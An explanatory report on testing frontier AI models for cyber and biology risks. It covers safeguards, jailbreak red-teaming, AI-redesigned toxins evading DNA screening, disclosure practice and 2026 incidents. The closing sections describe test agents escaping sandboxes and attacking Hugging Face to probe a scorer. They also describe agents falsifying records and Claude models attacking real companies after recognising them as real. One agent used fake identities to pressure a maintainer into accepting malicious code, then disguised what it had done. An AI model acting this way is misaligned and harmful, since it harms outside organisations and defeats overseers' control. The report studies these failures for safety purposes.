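Stricter refusals would make Astra much less useful to security professionals, so OpenAI gives vetted users a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company measured how often each version completed different kinds of security work.

| Task | Astra with standard safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
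| Authorised testing of systems by attacking them | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so vetted users still face limits. But the gap between 2.4 and 92 per cent makes a trusted account very valuable to a criminal. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, which helps prevent theft but doesn't stop a member from misusing the access.

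OpenAI and Anthropic have similar programmes for biology. OpenAI vets organisations and reviews what they intend to do, and Anthropic developed its programme with the US government. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the procedures pharmaceutical companies already use for handling dangerous material. This would make vetting easier for large companies, but independent researchers and small laboratories without such procedures may find it harder to qualify. OpenAI also restricts access to its cyber programme in places it considers high-risk, which could exclude legitimate defenders there.

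### Red-teaming the safeguards

Once the safeguards are in place, testers try to get past them in a second round of red teaming. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. An attacker who needs months of help would benefit far more from such a jailbreak than from a trick that works once.

Experts in jailbreaks often cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and biologists seldom know how to attack a model, so OpenAI pairs them for its most sophisticated tests. For ChatGPT agent, 16 experienced testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the weakness behind each of those 16 submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

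For Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures need careful reading:

- OpenAI tested the models without the filters that protect the public product, so the remaining 8.5 per cent would still have to get past those filters.
- Other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. This makes the older models look worse than they would in ordinary use. On similar prompts about high-risk biology, Sol refused only 5.8 per cent and Astra 97.3 per cent.
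- Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement is unlikely to be only a memory of familiar attacks.

Even a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 59 per cent. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers, and counts the defence as successful only if it holds through every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

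OpenAI then attacked the complete system, with the filters on. Its automated attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers cannot. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies also tested the system and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. They looked for jailbreaks that obtained forbidden help without making the model less capable, because some jailbreaks get past a refusal but make the model's answers too poor to be useful. None of the four found one that met OpenAI's criteria.

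That result is encouraging, but such a jailbreak may still exist. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on the older GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours.

Tests of safeguards should also measure how much harmless work they block. In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. But they also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, nearly five times Sol's 1 per cent.

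### Who decides where the line is?

At every stage so far, the developer has set the threshold, judged whether its model reached it and decided which safeguards were enough. It can also rewrite the rules, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Critics argue that such commitments offer little protection when they become expensive to keep.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original 2023 policy as based on "if-then" commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0 replaced much of this structure in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4. The revisions included a change in May to the threshold for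 novel biological weapons.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the February change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A commitment that a company can change when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders little reason to expect restraint, though there is a reasonable case for flexibility. Anthropic wrote the first version when language models were mostly chatbots, and it could not have foreseen which tests would still be useful in 2026.

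Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that cyber abilities drove more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* indicates that the company assesses cyber risks under a separate compliance framework. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, but outsiders cannot easily check all of its safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the company's 2025 system card, complains that OpenAI's standard for protecting model weights is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it has been met.

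Developers can say that they no longer rely only on their own tests. SecureBio, Irregular and the AI Security Institute all examined Astra before its release, and METR and the institute were among those that tested the model behind Fable 5.2. Anthropic publishes its risk reports and has had outsiders review parts of them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers.

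The reports have also revealed failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that for eleven months after Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025, they did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because the company had disclosed alarming facts when it did not have to.

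This disclosure is good evidence that publication can expose mistakes, but it came months after the gap had closed. External testers can give earlier warning, though they usually depend on the developer for access and time. They can correct a developer's factual errors more easily than its judgement. If OpenAI had rated Astra High instead of Critical, Irregular could have published the same scores but would have had no power to change the rating or stop the release.

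## How do findings help outsiders repair their defences?

A developer's safeguards cover only its own model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well in Anthropic's exploit-writing tests. Suppose Mythos Preview could have found a flaw in a hospital's record system that April. The restriction would have stopped criminals from finding it with that model, but by September they could have searched with GLM-5.3 instead. The hospital would be safer only if somebody had repaired the flaw in the meantime.

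Many AI tools that design proteins are open source, and people already have copies, so it may be impossible to restrict them. Any protection then has to come at a later step, such as when somebody orders the DNA for a design.

Specific findings help outsiders more than general ones. If a red team finds a faulty line of code, the software's maintainer can correct it. But if the team finds that a model can take over a simulated company network, there is no single fault to correct, and the team can only urge organisations to strengthen their defences in general.

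### Can AI-redesigned proteins pass DNA screening?

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialised company. Many of these companies first use software to compare the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens, and also check who the customer is. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a non-profit that promotes safeguards in biology, explained on a Microsoft podcast that biological threats cannot do harm until somebody physically produces them, which makes DNA production a good place for a safeguard. Cyberattacks have no equally clear checkpoint.

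The software is weak because it looks for similarity. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids largely determines the protein's shape, which largely determines what it does. There are 20 kinds of amino acid and an average protein is about 300 amino acids long, so there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible chains of that length. Very different chains can fold into similar shapes. A list of known toxins therefore cannot include every chain that might act like one.

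In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They asked whether open-source design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape, and perhaps its effect, but got past DNA companies' screening. They generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin and asked two large companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check them. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2025).

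A larger team then extended the test to 72 harmful proteins, about 76,000 designs and four screening tools. *Science* published the results in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The team made none of the proteins and relied on computer predictions to judge which designs might still work.

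The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones. Some tools did much worse than others, and one flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). Most of the software's makers then issued patches. Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72 per cent after the patches, while Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues give 97 per cent in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study. The lower figure appears to cover all the variants, including many that probably would not work. The higher figure covers only those predicted to be more likely to keep their natural function, so it is the better guide to safety if the predictions are sound.

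The remaining 3 per cent is a share of designs, and the chance of a successful attack is probably much lower. An attacker would need a design that both passes screening and works, and each flagged order could draw attention to the customer. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether current design tools can produce such designs. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) interpret its results as evidence that design tools may not yet be good enough.

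### What the patches leave open

The 2026 paper also tested whether the patched tools could recognise a redesigned protein from short pieces of its DNA. Two of the four did so reliably with pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. In guidance from 2024, the US government asked for screening of pieces of 200 nucleotides or more, and recommended that tools be able to handle 50 by October 2026.

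All four tools still rely on similarity, and they flagged fewer pieces as the designs moved further from the natural protein. A better design model could therefore make the patches useless. Wittmann and colleagues think today's models mostly can't produce designs that different, but want replacements ready before that changes. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest place to begin. Early work on such software is under way, but none of it is ready to screen real orders.

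Patches also do nothing at companies that don't screen. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the US think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that incomplete coverage can work as long as outsiders cannot tell which providers screen, because an attacker who picks a company blindly will probably be caught.

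Other experts have different priorities. Ticong quotes Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who wants protections built into the design tools. That could work for tools that companies run as a service, but it would be much harder for open-source ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that attention to software flaws may distract from secret state weapons programmes. A state could presumably make its own DNA, so better screening would do little to stop it.

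Nobody can count the attacks the patches have prevented. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The work looks less urgent with so few attempts, but the team could also repair the weakness before anyone was known to have used it.

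### Telling the people who can fix it

Horvitz's team had to inform the makers of the screening software without informing attackers. It first shared its ricin paper with a few trusted contacts, some in government. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised against distributing it.

Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle zero-days. They pointed him to the computer emergency response team, a small group that coordinates the response to a newly found flaw. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This rule was sensible because secrecy gains little against people who could quickly find the answer themselves.

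The group worked in confidence for ten months. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the group distributed the patch to DNA companies worldwide. Microsoft delayed public disclosure until the companies had widely adopted the patch.

Software researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details later. By convention, the finder waits 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. A 90-day limit would probably have been too short for the DNA study, because the team had to invent a repair and persuade competing companies to adopt it.

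### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gave defenders the model so that they could search their own software before others had a comparable tool. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, normally starts with one person finding one flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. These members are a sensible choice because a repair to a major browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it, including organisations outside the project.

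The flaws that Mythos Preview found include one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have repaired both.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update to the launch announcement, reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic does not say what share of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

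Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model, since Mozilla may also have searched more code or spent more money the second time, but the repairs benefit Firefox's users whatever the cause of the increase.

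### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code runs much of the internet. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table tracks the serious ones from discovery to repair.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
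| Security experts checked them | 1,752 |
| The experts confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| The experts also confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers about them | 530 |
| The maintainers patched them | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only about 14 per cent of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Nobody had checked 175 of these before they were reported, because some maintainers had asked for the raw reports. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

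Part of the shortfall is due to timing, because many reports were still well within the 90-day window. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But it accepts that there is also a real problem. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

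Businesses that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model with weaker cyber abilities than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can assign its own staff to the repairs, while an outsider has to wait for a maintainer. A model that is better at finding flaws would only add to the open-source backlog. Maintainers need more people to check reports and write patches, or AI tools they trust to do some of that work. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and is helping one programme support maintainers in sorting reports, but these measures are small compared with the thousands of serious flaws.

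The backlog is dangerous because attackers with GLM-5.3 could search the same public code and find any flaw still in the queue.

Glasswing's membership was also narrow at first. A company that makes software for a few dozen hospitals is unlikely to appear on a list of critical suppliers, although a flaw in its product could seriously harm those hospitals. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded a separate programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and said Glasswing's members would move into it.

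### From release to installation

A patch protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers target those who haven't. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainer changed and work out what was wrong. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an N-day, in contrast to a zero-day, and they call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

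Defenders used to have some time, because this comparison was slow and few experts could do it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2020, the security company Mandiant reported that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 such flaws it analysed.

In June 2026, Anthropic measured how much faster a model could turn a security patch into an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos Preview and several public Claude models on patches for Firefox and Windows. The models could read Firefox's source code, but for Windows they had to work from the compiled program, which is considerably harder.

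| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8, the next best | 2 | 0 |
| Typical wait for the repair | 19 days from the public code change to the release (median) | 7 days to reach 90% of devices on a managed update service |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The patch behind the first exploit was visible in Mozilla's public code for 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out. An attacker with such a model could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each.

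These exploits are only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests ran the component that executes code from web pages separately from the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker would still have to choose victims, reach their computers and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge these steps but conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The experiment supports their claim about cost better than their claim about expertise, because Anthropic's researchers prepared the tools and test machines and no novice took part.

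The result still undermines the assumption behind coordinated disclosure that a patch doesn't reveal the flaw it fixes. If a model can work out the flaw from the patch within hours, waiting 45 days after the patch to explain it does little to hinder an attacker, and most of the protection has to come from installing patches faster.

Projects like Glasswing make slow patching a more pressing problem, because every repair starts a new patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Organisations that already struggle to install updates may fall further behind as each missed update becomes more dangerous.

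Organisations also cannot safely concentrate on the flaws that their suppliers consider easiest to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and built a complete exploit for one in the lowest category. Microsoft based its ratings on how hard flaws are for human researchers to exploit, which may be a poor guide to how hard they are for a model to exploit.

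Some suppliers have started to shorten the gap. Mozilla, for example, has moved its minor Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But faster updates leave less time for testing, and a faulty update can stop a factory or a hospital just as an attack can. Medical devices and industrial controls also often allow repairs only during fixed maintenance periods. For such systems, Xiao and colleagues' longer-term suggestion that developers rewrite critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors is more promising, because there would be fewer flaws to patch.

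### What governments do with findings

When a test reveals a general ability, a government has no patch to distribute. In December 2026, after both Astra models had solved Zero Energy, the UK's NCSC used the result to press organisations to improve their ordinary defences. Infosecurity Magazine lists the advice that the NCSC's Peter Haigh gave:

- Take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and know who is responsible for each system that remains connected.
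- Find and deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Monitor continuously for signs of an intrusion, and be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running.
- Disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.
- Use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise responding to incidents.

Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new but said that the urgency was. Much of the advice matches what the test revealed. The models in Zero Energy sought an administrator's credentials and obtained them on a network where nobody was watching the alerts. Monitoring and better protection for administrators' accounts would have made it harder for the models to get the credentials and to go unnoticed.

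Repairing flaws within hours is much harder. Even the managed Windows service in Anthropic's study takes a week to reach most devices, and a small charity or local council may have nobody on duty at night. Such organisations would probably gain more from disconnecting what they don't need, which protects them against flaws that nobody has found yet. A general warning also leaves each organisation to decide whether to act, and the NCSC's advice doesn't provide the money or staff to do so.

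In biology, governments can turn findings into standards, as in the US guidance on DNA screening, and check what companies do in practice. NIST placed test orders with a DNA provider to see how it screened sequences and customers. The provider followed up on nine orders before supplying the sequences, but it recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so the exercise shows less about how it would treat a stranger. NIST has also tested in the laboratory whether proteins redesigned by AI still work, the main question left open by Microsoft's computer-only study.

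### What should researchers publish?

Researchers who find a weakness have to decide how much to reveal. One team showed that a drug-discovery model could design about 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, in less than six hours. The team published the warning but withheld the molecules' structures because it considered them too dangerous, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025).

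This kind of secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the data and other researchers from building on the work. It also makes biased reporting hard to detect. A developer might overstate a danger to impress investors or to discourage competitors from releasing open models, or understate it if it has a product to launch.

Before publishing the DNA study, Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The team settled on a system of tiered access, which IBBIS runs:

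1. The team sorts its data and code by how dangerous they are, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
2. A researcher who wants access gives IBBIS their name, institution and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. A successful applicant signs an agreement, which includes a duty of confidentiality, before receiving anything.

The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has subsided, and they provide for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed one like it before.

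Tiered access is better than asking readers to trust the authors, because at least some independent scientists can repeat the analysis. But most readers still have to rely on what others tell them. A committee may also favour applicants from famous institutions, and an agreement cannot retrieve a leaked file.

Independent checks are especially useful here because several members of the research team work for companies that make or use the screening software. Their knowledge was essential to the repair, but they were also helping to judge their own products. The 2026 paper also conceals which tool belongs to which company. This keeps attackers from seeking out a DNA provider with weak screening, but a provider that wants better software can't see which tool did best unless it gets the information privately. IFP's argument raises a similar problem, because a public list of companies that don't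 screen might shame some of them into starting but would show attackers where to order until they did.

For many flaws that still lacked a patch, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash to make its secret claims easier to check later. A hash is a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company has not altered the text since publishing the hash. Until then, the hash cannot show that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to judge Anthropic's claims from the flaws it has already disclosed and from what maintainers confirm.

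Whether secrecy should end depends mainly on whether a repair exists. Once most users have installed a patch, the details of a software flaw lose much of their value to attackers, and other developers can learn from them, so there is good reason to set a publication date in advance. A new toxin has no equivalent patch, and a dangerous design might stay dangerous for decades. The DNA study falls between these cases. The companies could patch their software, but the redesigned sequences might still help somebody who orders from a company that doesn't screen. Researchers could therefore publish how often screening failed and how they repaired it, while keeping the sequences restricted.

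### Reporting dangerous capabilities to governments

Governments learned of both discoveries largely because the people who made them chose to get in touch. Horvitz had contacts in the US government, and Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials. A small company, or one in another country, might not know whom to call.

In 2023, Anthropic called for a channel between laboratories and governments, which would make such contact routine. At Glasswing's launch, the company also suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually run large security projects of this kind. That body would depend less on one developer's choice of partners.

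A reporting channel for AI capabilities would be harder to run than one for software flaws. A flaw in Firefox goes to Mozilla, which can repair it. But if a developer finds that its model can help novices with a difficult step in virology, no single organisation can remove the risk. DNA companies might tighten their screening, health agencies might prepare treatments, and other developers might test their own models for the same ability. Somebody would have to decide whom to tell and how much detail to give each of them. A government is well placed to do this because it can combine the finding with secret intelligence about who is trying to obtain such help.

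The developer would also have to report early. If it waited until it had publicly declared that a model had reached a threshold, defenders might get only days. Even Astra's release came less than four weeks after OpenAI's first public warning about the model, and Mozilla's competitors or a DNA company might need longer than that to prepare a repair. Reporting at the first credible sign would give defenders more time but produce more false alarms, and officials who receive too many may be overwhelmed, like the open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down.

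## Can the tests themselves cause harm?

During cyber security tests in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations, and one model tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. Cyber tests are unusually prone to such incidents because testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it tools and ask it to attack something, often thousands of times, and persistent, inventive models do best.

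In the three best-documented cases, the models reached the internet in different ways.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Blocked, but the agents broke out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| **How the tester found out** | A security alert, eight days after the intrusion began | A search of old transcripts | A security alert, on the fourth day |
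| **Known damage** | Intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems | Intrusions into several organisations' systems | No real-world harm found |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, both with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they could install software through an internal service. Some agents used that service to leave one another messages, and found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

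*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

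In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the intrusion did nothing for their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have removed their motive to learn about the scorer.

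Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

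OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and later that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found a new route the next day. OpenAI later calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running such a monitor on these tests.

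### How independent was the investigation?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company defined the scope, which excluded most of the earlier warning signs and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

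Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. The finding about the scorer is still fairly convincing, because it rests on thousands of the agents' messages as well as their reasoning. The report is much less informative about why OpenAI missed the warnings, because that question was outside its scope.

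### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the research model from use and encrypted it. While training was paused, it also strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. Under the new design, a break-in at one point should not be enough to give an agent access to the internet. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw what the agents were doing and let them continue.

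The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they cannot complete it. Removing impossible tasks would help too, but testers cannot always tell in advance whether a hard task is impossible.

### Claude models in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

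- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
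- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first search missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no other incident as severe.

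US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught any of them. The January incident strengthens this complaint, since it went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

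### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the models access to the live internet because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

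In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left instructions that later agents found and used. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

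On the day AISI disclosed this, a private security tester also reported that models had attacked real systems, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Meta has had such cases too.

### Badly built tests or reckless models?

Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes critics who said that AISI obviously should not have given the models open internet access. Others objected to calling the models "rogue", since testers had asked them to hack and should have expected it.

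In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Claude had said in its reasoning that the systems it attacked were simulated, and Anthropic largely believed it. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that judgement. The company now thinks Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

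Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts and changing what they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the task's history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal research model, whose decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, continued its attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have helped in its case.

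Poor isolation explains how the Claude models reached real systems, and Anthropic believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. Poor isolation explains less of OpenAI's case, in which agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. AISI's case also involved faulty prompts, which made the task seem impossible within its limits in some runs. But agents misbehaved even in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

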